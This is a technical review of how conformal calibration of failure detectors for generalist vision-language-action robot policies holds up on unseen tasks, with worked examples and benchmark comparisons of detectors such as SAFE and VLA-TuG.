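# Transferring Calibrated Failure Detectors for Generalist Robot Policies to Unseen Tasks and Environments

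## What does a calibrated failure detector promise?

A failure detector for a robot is a program that runs alongside the robot's control policy. At every step it computes a score for how likely the current attempt is to fail, and it raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Calibration sets that threshold. Usually, an engineer runs the robot a few dozen times, collects the scores from the successful attempts, and chooses a threshold that later successes will rarely pass. Conformal prediction, a branch of statistics, provides a proof that the rate of these false alarms will stay below a stated percentage. The proof holds only if the later successes come from the same distribution as the ones used for calibration. Robots that face new tasks and environments are the most likely to break this condition, and they also most need a failure detector.

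### The policy and how often it fails

Most of the generalist robot policies considered here are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the mushroom on the plate", and output actions. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way to build one. Developers take a pretrained vision-language model and train it further on recordings of robots until it can predict a short sequence of future actions from recent camera frames, the arm's joint positions and the instruction. The robot carries out the first part of that sequence and takes new pictures, and the model predicts again. One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout, and each rollout is labeled a success or a failure.

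A policy that is dependable on one task can be poor on another. *SAFE* (2025), which introduced a detector of the same name, reports that VLAs have success rates of 80–90% on tasks from their training data and 30–60% on new ones. Newer models do better. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7, a model from Physical Intelligence, has success rates often above 90% on seen tasks and 60–80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot.

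Success rates are much lower on harder tests. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) used a Franka arm, a common research robot, to test policies on 20 tasks whose verbs never occur in the training data, with two attempts at each task. Out of 40 attempts per policy, Physical Intelligence's earlier π0.5 succeeded in 3 (7.5%), Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 in 5 (12.5%), and DreamZero, a policy built on a video generator, in 9 (22.5%). In simulation, *X2Real* (2026) found that all four policies it tested performed worse when conditions differed from the training distribution; one fell from 53.9% success to 34.3%. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) tested 12 VLAs and found that their performance without task-specific training was still limited and did not improve steadily with model size.

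Part of the spread comes from the ambiguity of "unseen". The DreamZero tests define a task as a motion plus a type of object, so after training on folding a red shirt, folding a black one counts as seen, but folding socks counts as unseen. Ai and colleagues concede that it is hard to establish which tasks are new with a training set as large as theirs, since a related skill may appear in the data under another label. Even in the most favorable results, a robot given a new instruction fails between one in five and two in five attempts.

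If a failure detector raises an alarm in time, the robot can stop, back up or ask a person for help. Older detectors were each trained and tested on a single task, which suits a robot that does one job. A detector for a generalist policy has to work on tasks it has no data for, just as the policy does, because nobody can collect rollouts and train a new detector for every instruction a user might type.

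### Scores, alarms and counts

The detector computes a failure score at each step. Some detectors compute it with a small neural network that takes the VLA's internal activations as input, others from how inconsistent the policy's successive plans are. The score need not be a probability, as long as higher means worse. The detector raises an alarm at the first step where the score reaches the threshold. With a constant threshold, a rollout triggers an alarm if and only if its maximum score, the highest failure score from start to finish, reaches that threshold.

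Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts, with these invented results:

| | Alarm at some point | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful rollouts | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Failed rollouts | 30 | 10 | 40 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts with an alarm, here 6 of 60, or 10%. The detection rate is the share of failed rollouts with an alarm, here 30 of 40, or 75%. An alarm that comes after the robot has dropped the pot still counts towards that 75%, so some researchers also report an early detection rate, which counts only alarms that come no later than the failure.

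Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Plotting one against the other for every possible threshold gives the ROC curve. The area under this curve, the ROC-AUC, summarises how well the scores separate failures from successes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ROC-AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout has a higher maximum score than a randomly chosen successful one.

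ROC-AUC does not depend on the choice of threshold. Adding the same constant to every score on a new task leaves the ROC-AUC unchanged, but a threshold fixed beforehand may then be lower than the score of every success.

The maximum also depends on how long a rollout lasts. The LIBERO simulator, a standard test bed for VLAs, stops a rollout when the robot succeeds and lets a failing one run to the time limit. A detector that only counted steps would therefore look perfect. When comparing ROC-AUC on LIBERO, *SAFE* cuts all rollouts of a task to the length of the shortest.

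### Setting the threshold by rank

The simplest calibrated threshold needs nothing beyond sorting. Take n successful rollouts that played no part in training the detector and write down their maximum scores, M₁ to Mₙ. Sort these from lowest to highest. Choose a target rate α, the false-alarm rate that the user is willing to accept, and compute

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The threshold is the k-th smallest of the maximum scores. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, call this max-conformal prediction.

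Now let the robot succeed once more, with maximum score Mₙ₊₁. Assume that the n + 1 successful rollouts are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Then nothing distinguishes the new rollout from the others, and its score is as likely to be the lowest of the n + 1 as the highest, or to take any place in between. Each place has probability 1/(n + 1). The new rollout triggers a false alarm only if its score lands above the k-th smallest calibration score, which puts it in place k + 1 or higher. There are n + 1 − k such places, so

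P(false alarm) = (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The inequality holds because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). Rounding up raises k by less than 1, so the probability is less than 1/(n + 1) below α. Both bounds hold if no two scores are equal. If ties are possible, for instance because a score saturates at 1, the alarm must go off only when a score is strictly above the threshold.

With 19 successful rollouts and α = 0.1, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score, which is the second highest of the 19. The score of a new successful rollout is equally likely to take any of 20 ranks, and only the top two trigger an alarm, so the false alarm rate is 2/20, or exactly 10%. Other sample sizes at the same α give the following results.

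| Successful calibration rollouts (n) | k | Threshold | Chance that a new success triggers an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | infinite | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | highest score | 1/10 = 10% |
| 14 | 14 | highest score | 1/15 = 6.7% |
| 19 | 18 | second highest | 2/20 = 10% |
| 99 | 90 | tenth highest | 10/100 = 10% |

In the first row, eight successful rollouts are too few to support a 10% guarantee. Even with the threshold set at the highest of their scores, a new success has a 1-in-9 chance, or 11.1%, of exceeding it. The rule therefore returns infinity, and the detector never raises an alarm. A finite threshold requires n to be at least 1/α − 1, which means 9 successes for 10%, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%.

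Those numbers are a practical constraint on real robots. Podolinsky and colleagues collected 399 rollouts on a Kinova arm, of which 254 failed. After they held out a task and split the remaining rollouts into training, validation, calibration and test sets, each calibration set contained only 12 to 14 successes, enough for target rates of about 7% or higher.

The argument does not depend on the shape of the score distribution, the design of the detector or the physics of the robot. It does require calibration rollouts that the detector has not learned from, because a network tends to give unusually low scores to the successes it trained on, and a new success would then rank too high. *SAFE* departs slightly from this requirement by using the same rollouts to set its threshold and choose the network's settings.

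### A threshold that moves with time

A constant threshold suits a score that stays around one level. Many scores rise during a rollout, some because they are running totals, and a constant threshold high enough for the end of a success is too high to catch anything at the start. The functional conformal band replaces the constant with a curve. To build it, *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) splits the successful calibration rollouts in two. The first part supplies the average score at each time step and, in the adaptive version, a measure of how widely the scores spread around it. Each rollout in the second part is then reduced to one number, its largest deviation from the average curve relative to that spread, and a high quantile of those numbers sets how far above the average the threshold runs. Since each rollout again contributes a single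 number, the rank argument still applies, and a new exchangeable success stays under the whole curve with probability at least 1 − α, provided the quantile uses the same rounding rule. When Xu and colleagues applied a moving threshold to STAC, a score based on disagreement between successive action plans, the average detection time on a simulated nut-placing task fell from 352 steps to 119. Successful rollouts there took about 151 steps, so the average detection with the constant threshold came after the task should have been finished.

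Splitting the data makes the sample-size problem worse, because only the second part counts towards the minimum. In their real-robot experiments, Xu and colleagues aimed for a 5% false-alarm rate but set the width of the band from as few as 12 successes, when the exact rule requires 19. A new success has a 1-in-13 chance of deviating more than all 12, so the lowest false-alarm rate such a band can guarantee is 7.7%. They noticed that changing α at the low end made little difference on the real robot. This happened because the quantile was already at the largest observed deviation and could not go higher.

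### What the guarantee leaves out

The 10% false-alarm rate is an average over both the new rollout and the random draw of calibration rollouts. Any one calibration set yields one threshold, whose true false-alarm rate may be well off the target. That rate exceeds x exactly when at most one of the 19 calibration scores falls in the top fraction x of the score distribution. If rollouts are independent, a user who calibrates once on 19 successes has a 42% chance of getting a detector whose false-alarm rate exceeds 10%, and about an 8% chance of getting one whose rate exceeds 20%. The standard deviation of the true rate falls from about 6.5 percentage points with 19 successes to about 2 with 199.

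Podolinsky and colleagues calibrated 14 times on LIBERO-X, a simulated benchmark, with 66 to 90 successes each time. The max-conformal threshold met its target on seen tasks in only 57–71% of runs, depending on the target. They take this as a sign that the method can give a false sense of safety. That is a fair warning to users, but the result is consistent with the method's guarantee, which holds only on average over calibration sets. With sets of this size, the threshold should meet its target in somewhat over half of runs. A procedure called Learn-then-Test gives a stronger guarantee, that its threshold will meet the stated rates with high probability over the draw of the calibration set. On seen tasks, it met those rates in every run where it produced a threshold, but for most of the targets it produced none in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs.

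Averaging over new rollouts can also hide differences between tasks. The overall false alarm rate can be 10% even if one task never triggers a false alarm and another, equally common, triggers one in a fifth of its successful rollouts.

The guarantee does not cover missed failures. A detector that outputs random numbers passes the calibration above; at α = 0.1, it raises an alarm in about 10% of successes and about 10% of failures. The infinite threshold never raises an alarm, so it produces no false alarms and detects no failures. A detector's detection rate depends on the quality of its scores and can be measured only on labelled failures.

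Nor is 1 − α the probability that an alarm is right, although the wording in *SAFE*, that a score outside the band lets one declare a failure "with nominal confidence" 1 − α, invites that reading. That probability depends on how often the policy fails. Write π for the share of rollouts that fail, D for the detection rate and F for the false-alarm rate. As Podolinsky and colleagues set out, Bayes' rule gives

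P(failure | alarm) = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

In the table of 100 attempts, 40% fail, and 30 of the 36 alarms (83%) are genuine. If the same detector monitors a better policy that fails 10% of the time, only 45% of its alarms are genuine, so more than half interrupt a robot that was doing fine.

The one assumption that the rank argument requires is exchangeability. In tests on seen tasks, an engineer can ensure it by collecting successful rollouts from a fixed set of tasks on one robot, shuffling them, and setting some aside for testing. The rollouts set aside are then exchangeable with the rest by construction. Rollouts from a task that nobody has thought of yet can't be included in the shuffle. If successes on that task tend to score higher than the calibration successes did, their ranks are no longer uniform and the 10% no longer follows. *SAFE* sets its threshold on seen tasks and runs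 its main test on unseen ones, and it acknowledges that the assumption may not hold between them. Users of a generalist robot will ask it to do things that the calibration set never contained, in kitchens that the engineer never visited, and perhaps with a different arm, so the promise may not hold for them.

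## Why does the guarantee fail on a new task?

Calibration produces a threshold, and the detector keeps using that threshold on every task the robot does afterwards. Call it t. On a new task, the false-alarm rate is

P(M > t, given that the rollout succeeds),

where M is the maximum score of a rollout on that task. Failed rollouts do not enter into it. If the robot fails twice as often on the new task but its successes score just as the calibration successes did, the false-alarm rate stays on target. If the failures score differently and the successes do not, the detection rate changes and the false-alarm rate stays put. So false alarms can only drift through the scores of successful rollouts. The same goes for a functional band, with a rollout's largest deviation from the average curve in place of M.

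### The threshold stays and the scores move

Suppose the maximum scores of successes on seen tasks follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and α = 0.1. With a large calibration set, the threshold is about the 90th percentile, 1.28. Now suppose successes on a new task score half a standard deviation higher on average, with the same spread. A success on that task triggers an alarm if its score is more than 1.28 − 0.5 = 0.78 above the new mean, which happens about 22% of the time. If successes score a full standard deviation higher, the margin shrinks to 0.28 and the false alarm rate rises to about 39%.

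To see the effect on missed failures, suppose also that failure scores on seen tasks have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and that all scores shift by the same amount on the new task.

| Shift of all scores on the new task | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1% | 39% | 0.92 |
| −0.5 | 4% | 59% | 0.92 |
| 0 | 10% | 76% | 0.92 |
| +0.5 | 22% | 89% | 0.92 |
| +1 | 39% | 96% | 0.92 |

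In the top row, the guarantee still holds, since the false alarm rate of 1% is below the 10% limit. But the detector now misses 61% of failures instead of 24%. This is arguably worse than too many false alarms, because it is hard to notice. A user will soon complain about alarms in two out of five good runs, but when the detector misses a failure, the robot appears to be doing well.

The false alarm rate can rise even if the average score stays the same. If successes on the new task still have mean 0 but a standard deviation of 1.5, about 20% of them exceed the threshold. The rate also rises by a larger factor when the target is stricter. A 1% target sets the threshold at 2.33, and an upward shift of one standard deviation then causes false alarms in 9% of successes, nine times the target.

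The same thing happens outside robotics. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) used conformal prediction to put intervals around forecasts of how much electricity two Australian states would exchange. The intervals should have contained the true value 90% of the time. They did so 85.2% of the time with the data in their original order, and 89.9% after the researchers shuffled the data, which makes them exchangeable. The researchers also forecast changes in the Democratic vote in the 2020 US presidential election, using counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the rest, and those intervals contained the true value only 74.3% of the time. Calibrating a robot on whichever tasks the laboratory had set up is more like the election example than the electricity one.

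### How far the rate can move

There is a general limit on the damage. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same values. For a fixed threshold, "the maximum score exceeds t" is one such event. So if the scores of new successes and calibration successes are a distance d apart, the probability of that event differs between them by at most d. Averaging over all the thresholds that calibration might have produced gives

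P(false alarm) ≤ α + d.

This argument assumes that the calibration rollouts are exchangeable with one another and only the new one is different. Barber and colleagues prove a bound that needs no assumption about the joint distribution. Let S be the list of all n + 1 maximum scores, with the new one last, and let Sⁱ be the same list after the new score and the i-th calibration score trade places. For the ordinary conformal threshold, their theorem becomes

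P(false alarm) ≤ α + [d(S, S¹) + d(S, S²) + … + d(S, Sⁿ)] / (n + 1),

where d(·,·) is the total variation distance between the distributions of the two lists. If the scores are exchangeable, trading places changes nothing, every distance is zero and the bound is α again. If the rollouts are independent, each term is at most 2dᵢ − dᵢ², where dᵢ is the distance between the distributions of the i-th calibration score and the new one. A companion theorem limits the error on the other side. When no two scores tie, the false-alarm rate cannot fall below α by more than the same sum plus 1/(n + 1).

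In the normal example, an upward shift of one standard deviation gives d = 0.38. The true false-alarm rate is then 39%, while the simple bound allows up to 48% and the general one up to 72%. A downward shift of the same size gives the same distance and bounds, but a true rate of 1%. Barber and colleagues point out that without further assumptions, nobody can tell in advance which way the error will go. The loss is also added to the target rate, so a distance of only 0.05 could turn a 1% target into 6%.

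The main obstacle to using the bound is that d is unknown. Estimating it requires successful rollouts of the new task, and anyone who has those can simply count how many score above the threshold, which is easier than estimating the distance between two distributions. Comparing camera images instead does not help. The bound also holds with the distance between the raw data, but a single picture is usually enough to tell two kitchens apart, so that distance is close to 1 and the bound allows any false-alarm rate. The distance between scores can be much smaller, because a score may ignore the color of the cupboards, but the user does not know whether it does. Barber and colleagues write that if the new data bear no resemblance to the old, neither their bound nor any other method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

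Robotics papers tend to acknowledge that their guarantees don't extend to new tasks. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) restricts its guarantee to successful rollouts from the calibration distribution and leaves performance elsewhere to be tested experimentally. Podolinsky and colleagues say much the same about unseen tasks, including for Learn-then-Test, whose stronger guarantee also requires exchangeable rollouts.

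### Unfamiliar objects and instructions

Many detectors take the policy's internal activations, or embeddings, as input. A new object or verb can produce embeddings unlike any in the detector's training data. A neural network's output on such inputs depends on how it happens to extrapolate, so the scores of successful rollouts could go up or down.

In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) show how visible such changes can be. They ran OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, on ten simulated tasks, under ordinary conditions and with seven kinds of change, including lighting, camera, object layout and instruction wording. They then trained a simple classifier on embeddings of the instruction and the first image, taken before the robot moved. On tasks held out of training, the classifier separated changed inputs from ordinary ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.945. Yet 751 of the 1,400 rollouts under changed conditions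 succeeded.

A detector that treated unfamiliarity as failure would have raised false alarms on most of the successful rollouts with changed inputs. At its standard cut-off, the classifier flagged 6% of the ordinary inputs and 85% (1,184) of the changed ones. Only 649 of the changed rollouts failed, so even if the classifier flagged all of those, it also flagged at least 535 of the 751 successes, or 71%. Zhu and colleagues instead add a second model that predicts failure from the robot's actions and later embeddings.

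Some detectors score novelty directly. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model, a network that predicts what the robot's cameras and joint sensors will register next, on normal runs only, and uses the model's uncertainty as the failure score. In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into a slot, the researchers changed the block from blue to orange or green to make the policy fail, and scores generally rose, as they wanted. But the detector would probably also give high scores to a generalist policy that handles orange blocks well.

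### Longer tasks and different timing

In one of the two detectors in *SAFE*, a small network outputs a number between 0 and 1 at each step, and the failure score is the sum of these numbers so far. The score therefore never decreases and can never exceed the number of steps taken. The real-robot tasks in *SAFE* have fixed lengths, from 200 steps for closing a drawer to 500 for unfolding a cloth.

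Suppose that the network outputs 0.1 at every step of every successful rollout, whatever the task. These outputs add up to a score of 20 over a 200-step success and 50 over a 500-step success. If an engineer calibrates on the short tasks and gets a constant threshold of 25, every long success will trigger an alarm just after step 250, even though its per-step outputs are the same as those of the short ones. If the engineer instead calibrates on the long tasks and gets a threshold of 55, the detector will miss a failing 200-step rollout whose outputs average 0.25, because its score reaches only 50.

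Scores that do not accumulate have a milder form of the problem, because a longer rollout has more chances to produce a high value. If each 100-step stretch has the same independent chance of crossing the threshold, and 10% of successful 200-step rollouts cross it, then 23% of successful 500-step rollouts will cross it.

A time-varying band looks like the natural cure, since it compares step 150 of the new rollout with step 150 of the calibration rollouts. *Foresight* (2026), which describes a detector for long tasks, gives the usual formula:

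δₜ = μₜ + q̂σₜ.

Here μₜ and σₜ are the average and spread of the calibration scores at step t, and q̂ is the conformal quantile. The band fits only as long as the same things happen at the same steps as in calibration. It also ends at the last step with calibration scores. If an engineer extends it as a flat line, a running total of scores on a slower task will rise above it.

Even on a task of the same length, the phases may come at different times. *ReAP* (2026), another paper on failure monitoring, points out that the normal level of risk in successful rollouts can differ between free motion, contact, grasping and placing. Suppose that in the calibration rollouts the arm is still moving through free space at step 40, where scores average 0.2 with a spread of 0.05. It grasps the object around step 90, where they average 0.5 with a spread of 0.1. With q̂ = 2, the threshold is 0.3 at step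 40 and 0.7 at step 90. On the new task the object is closer, and the robot grasps it at step 40 with a score of 0.5. This normal grasp triggers an alarm, which a constant threshold of 0.7 would have avoided.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) reports that time-varying thresholds made its detector more accurate overall than a constant threshold did, but raised false alarms more often in tests of generalization, because the policy did subtasks in a different order or at an inconsistent pace. *ReAP* compares bands indexed by absolute time, by the fraction of the rollout completed and by fixed stages of execution. Measuring time as a fraction removes differences in overall speed, but the robot does not know a rollout's length until it ends, and the fraction does not correct for subtasks done in a new order.

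### A different mix of tasks

The false-alarm rate can change when the mix of tasks changes, even if each task stays the same. Suppose half the successes in the calibration set come from an easy task and half from a hard one, and the resulting threshold flags 2% of the easy successes and 18% of the hard ones. The average is 10%, which is the target rate. If the hard task later accounts for 80% of the successes, the rate rises to 14.8%, and it falls to 5.2% if the easy task accounts for 80% instead.

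Successful rollouts may well get higher failure scores on hard tasks than on easy ones. A rollout still counts as a success if the gripper misses the mushroom and picks it up on another try. Such recoveries are likely to be more common on hard tasks. A detector that responds to missed grasps will give them high scores, which is reasonable because many rollouts that begin with a miss end in failure.

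Calibration sets also over-represent easy tasks, because calibration uses only successful rollouts and easy tasks produce more of them. In one of the simulated tests in *SAFE*, the policy succeeded in 88% of attempts to put an eggplant in a basket and 43% of attempts to stack cubes, so equal numbers of rollouts would yield about twice as many successes for the eggplant task. For the real robot, *SAFE* instead collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks. That balances the tasks, but users are unlikely to request them in equal proportions either. A guarantee for new tasks would have to treat tasks, rather than rollouts, as the random draws, and ten calibration tasks would then provide only ten draws, however many rollouts each has.

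The share of failures also varies between tasks, which changes the probability that an alarm is right. When Podolinsky and colleagues held out an entire skill, such as pushing buttons, the failure share on the held-out tasks sometimes differed a lot from the share in the calibration set. This was the main reason their lower bound on the probability that an alarm is right failed on some unseen tasks. Most of the errors disappeared when they calculated the bound with the failure share of the unseen tasks, which a user would not know at the start.

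### An updated policy

Developers retrain their policies, and a detector that takes a policy's embeddings as input depends on the particular version. *SAFECAST* (2026), a method for making detectors more robust to changed scenes and instructions, keeps the VLA fixed while training, calibrating and testing the detector. Most calibration arguments rely on this as an unstated assumption. After an update, the same image and instruction may produce different embeddings, so scores can shift even on tasks that the calibration set covered. In the extreme case, the old detector's scores are meaningless for the new policy. *SAFE* used two versions of one policy that the policy's developers had trained separately for two robots, and it trained a separate detector for each version because their internal features differed.

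Starting again takes little computing time. The detector by Podolinsky and colleagues trains in 6.8 seconds on one graphics card and calibrates in less than two milliseconds. The slow part is running the robot to record new successes. An engineer could feed old recordings through the new policy to get new embeddings, but the new policy would have moved the arm differently, so the recordings do not show what its own successes look like.

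The robot and its surroundings also change, even without an update. Ward and colleagues say their thresholds may misestimate error rates in long deployments because environments and operator behavior change, hardware wears and sensors drift.

### Good ranking with a useless threshold

All these causes can do harm either by shifting the scores of successes and failures together or by making them overlap more. Only the added overlap lowers ROC-AUC.

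Suppose calibration gives a threshold of 0.28, which 10% of successes on seen tasks exceed. Three things might happen on a new task.

| On the new task | Successes score | Failures score | ROC-AUC | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores rise | 0.40–0.60 | 0.70–0.95 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| All scores fall | 0.02–0.10 | 0.15–0.25 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Scores lose their meaning | as in calibration | same as successes | 0.5 | 10% | 10% |

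When all scores rise, the ROC-AUC is perfect, but the detector raises an alarm on every rollout and is useless until someone moves the threshold to about 0.65. When all scores fall, the ranking is just as good, but the detector never raises an alarm. When the scores no longer separate failures from successes, the detector does no better than chance. A modest number of successes on the new task would be enough to find a new threshold that fixes the first two cases, but no threshold can fix the third.

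In published results, better ranking has not always come with better calibration. On unseen LIBERO tasks, the detectors in *SAFE* ranked rollouts better for the policy π0-FAST (ROC-AUC of 0.80 to 0.84) than for OpenVLA (0.72 to 0.73). But on the one task split for which the paper plots false alarms, the rate stayed close to the target for OpenVLA and exceeded it for π0-FAST.

Shifts in scores between tasks can also lower a ROC-AUC that pools several tasks. Suppose successes score 0.1 and failures 0.3 on one new task, while successes score 0.5 and failures 0.7 on another. The ranking is perfect within each task. But when the two tasks are pooled in equal numbers, the failures of the first rank below the successes of the second, so the ROC-AUC falls to 0.75.

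## How well do detectors recognise failures on unseen tasks?

How well a detector's scores separate failures from successes on unseen tasks limits what recalibration can achieve, because no threshold helps if the scores don't separate them. In simulation, the best detectors do this almost as well on unseen tasks as on seen ones when the tasks are similar, but considerably worse when an unseen task needs a new skill. On real robot arms, results range from slightly better than chance to nearly as good as on seen tasks.

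### The failure zone

The detectors in *SAFE* use activations from the last layer of the VLA, just before the model turns them into actions. That layer produces several vectors per step, such as one per output token, and SAFE reduces them to a single embedding by averaging them or keeping only the first or last.

The case for detecting failures from a policy's internal embeddings rests on a plot in *SAFE*, which projects embeddings of the policy π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, a suite of ten long tasks in the LIBERO simulator, onto two dimensions. Embeddings from failing rollouts gather in one region, the "failure zone", whatever the task. In one example, the embeddings stay outside the zone until the robot drops a pot, then move into it. If failure looks the same in the embeddings on every task, a detector trained on some tasks should work on others.

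How compact the failure zone looks depends on how the policy fails. In LIBERO, π0-FAST mostly fails by producing unstable actions that move the arm into odd poses and out of the camera's view. OpenVLA tends to freeze or shake in place, and its failures form many small clusters instead of one zone. On a real Franka arm, the same kind of plot shows no clear separation. *SAFE* suggests that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common.

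The first detector, SAFE-MLP, is the one whose failure score sₜ is a running total. It adds up the outputs, each between 0 and 1, of a two-layer network that looks at one embedding at a time. Training minimizes

t − sₜ at every step of a failed rollout, and sₜ at every step of a successful one.

The first detector's loss is lowest when its network outputs 1 throughout failures and 0 throughout successes. The second detector, SAFE-LSTM, uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. Its score sₜ is a number between 0 and 1, and its loss is the usual one for yes-or-no classification, −log sₜ for failures and −log(1 − sₜ) for successes. For both detectors, training labels every step of a failed rollout as a failure, including the steps before anything has gone wrong. Training takes less than a minute.

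### From simulation to a real arm

For LIBERO-10, *SAFE* picks three of the ten tasks at random as unseen, trains on 60% of the rollouts from the other seven, and repeats this with three different splits. It also uses SimplerEnv, a simulator with two robots, where one of each robot's four tasks is unseen. On the Franka arm, three of 13 tasks are unseen, with five splits. The table gives the average ROC-AUC.

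| Detector | Simulation, seen | Simulation, unseen | Franka, seen | Franka, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 0.814 | 0.780 | 0.868 | 0.642 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.823 | 0.770 | 0.773 | 0.587 |
| Nearest neighbors (cosine) | 0.813 | 0.739 | 0.802 | 0.595 |
| LogpZO | 0.797 | 0.710 | 0.644 | 0.522 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.803 | 0.675 | 0.755 | 0.539 |
| RND | 0.746 | 0.660 | 0.620 | 0.458 |

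The last three detectors model where embeddings usually lie. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding is from the center of a set of embeddings, relative to the set's spread in that direction. RND and LogpZO train networks to recognize familiar data. *SAFE* fits each detector once to successes and once to failures, then subtracts one result from the other to get the failure score. In simulation, these three lose 0.09 to 0.13 on unseen tasks, while the two SAFE detectors lose 0.03 and 0.05. This is probably because an embedding from a new task is far from both the successes and the failures, so the difference between the two results depends more on what the scene looks like than on how the attempt is going.

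On the Franka, SAFE-MLP's score fell the most, by 0.226 to 0.642. It was still the highest score on unseen tasks, but not far above chance. Part of the drop may come from which tasks were assigned to the unseen group, because STAC-Single, which compares successive action plans and learns nothing from rollouts, also fell, from 0.452 to 0.380. In simulation, a detector based on how much ten sampled actions vary scored almost the same on seen and unseen tasks (0.713 and 0.708), which suggests that the unseen tasks there were no harder to judge.

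Results vary widely between splits. The standard deviation of SAFE-MLP's unseen ROC-AUC is 0.05 to 0.12 in the four simulated settings and 0.06 on the Franka. Its lead over the best alternative is only about 0.04 both in simulation and on the Franka, so a different split of tasks could change the order of the top detectors. Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.528 on unseen SimplerEnv tasks with a standard deviation of 0.32, so on at least one split it must have usually given successes higher failure scores than failures.

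A detector can also get a good ROC-AUC by recognizing hard tasks instead of failing attempts. Suppose one unseen task fails 90% of the time and another 10%, with equal numbers of rollouts. Scoring every rollout of the first task 1 and every rollout of the second 0 gives an ROC-AUC of 0.90 on the pooled data, but doesn't distinguish failures from successes within either task. This effect may contribute to the results on LIBERO, where SAFE-MLP caught 40% of π0-FAST's failures after the first time step, when the robot had hardly moved. It cannot explain SAFE-MLP's ROC-AUC of 0.848 on SimplerEnv, where each robot has only one unseen task. Recognizing hard tasks cannot help on the Franka either, because every task contributed 30 successes and 30 failures.

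### Removing the clock

Failed rollouts in LIBERO last longer than successful ones, so a running total would give them higher scores just because of their length. To prevent this, *SAFE* cuts all rollouts of a task to the length of the shortest before ranking them. SimplerEnv and the Franka tests don't need this correction because all rollouts of a task there have the same length.

The shortest rollout is normally the fastest success, so the cut removes any failure that begins after that point, and the score may understate how well the detector would do in use. People who watched the failed rollouts also found some that looked fine until time ran out, which no detector could be expected to pick out early.

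### Training on the steps before a failure

An alarm is of little use once the robot has dropped the pot. Podolinsky and colleagues argue that a detector trained on whole failed rollouts mostly learns what the aftermath of a failure looks like. Their detector, VLA-TuG, trains only on the steps up to the failure. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash estimated from the videos when each failure began, for about one cent per failed rollout. If no single mistake marked the failure, the failure time is when a person would have taken over.

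VLA-TuG uses activations from a middle layer of the VLA instead of the last one. It averages them separately for the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction, joins the three averages, and feeds them to a recurrent network. The network predicts both the failure score and the kind of failure, such as a missed grasp or the wrong object.

For most of their tests, Podolinsky and colleagues ran Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 on 218 tasks from LIBERO-X and held tasks out in three ways. The new-task split holds out 43 individual tasks, but similar ones may remain in training. The new-combination split holds out 56 tasks whose combination of skill, object, landmark, spatial relation and length never occurs in training, though each element does occur there. The new-skill split holds out one entire skill at a time, such as pushing buttons, for each of eight skills.

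Their measure is the area under the curve of early detection rate against false-alarm rate F, up to F = 0.4, because they consider a detector impractical if it interrupts more than 40% of successes:

area = 100 × (1/0.4) × ∫₀^0.4 (early detection rate at F) dF.

A perfect detector scores 100. A detector that raises alarms on randomly chosen rollouts catches a share F of failures, some of them too late, so its area is at most 100 × (1/0.4) × (0.4²/2) = 20. A score around 20 is therefore little better than chance, which corresponds to a ROC-AUC of 0.5.

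| Detector (seen → unseen) | New task | New combination | New skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 67.9 → 40.2 | 67.0 → 47.0 | 67.8 → 39.0 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 64.6 → 40.4 | 64.7 → 41.2 | 62.5 → 30.1 |
| SAFE-MLP | 59.3 → 42.3 | 53.7 → 46.2 | 56.8 → 23.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 69.6 → 30.6 | 64.4 → 22.3 | 71.2 → 15.9 |

Of the four detectors, Mahalanobis distance performs best on the seen tasks of the new-skill split but no better than random alarms on the unseen tasks. VLA-TuG's advantage over random alarms on the unseen tasks is about 40% of its advantage on the seen tasks, and SAFE-LSTM's is about 25%.

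Podolinsky and colleagues report that VLA-TuG's lead over SAFE-LSTM grows with the novelty of the tasks, from −1% on new tasks to 14% on new combinations and 30% on new skills. SAFE-MLP is slightly ahead of VLA-TuG on new tasks and within a point of it on new combinations. VLA-TuG clearly leads SAFE-MLP only on new skills, where its standard deviation across the eight skills is 7.0. New combinations should be harder than new tasks, but three of the four detectors did better on them. Each of those two splits has one fixed set of held-out tasks, and a different set might reverse the order.

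An ablation supports the idea about labels, at least on LIBERO-X. VLA-TuG's score on new skills drops from 39.0 to 21.6 when it trains on every step of a failed rollout, as SAFE does, and to 17.0 when the failure label covers only the 2.4 seconds before the failure and everything after it. Late alarms don't count towards the score, however, which favors training on the early steps. On LIBERO-10, where Podolinsky and colleagues hid parts of the scene from the camera to produce more failures, the choice of labels made little consistent difference on unseen tasks.

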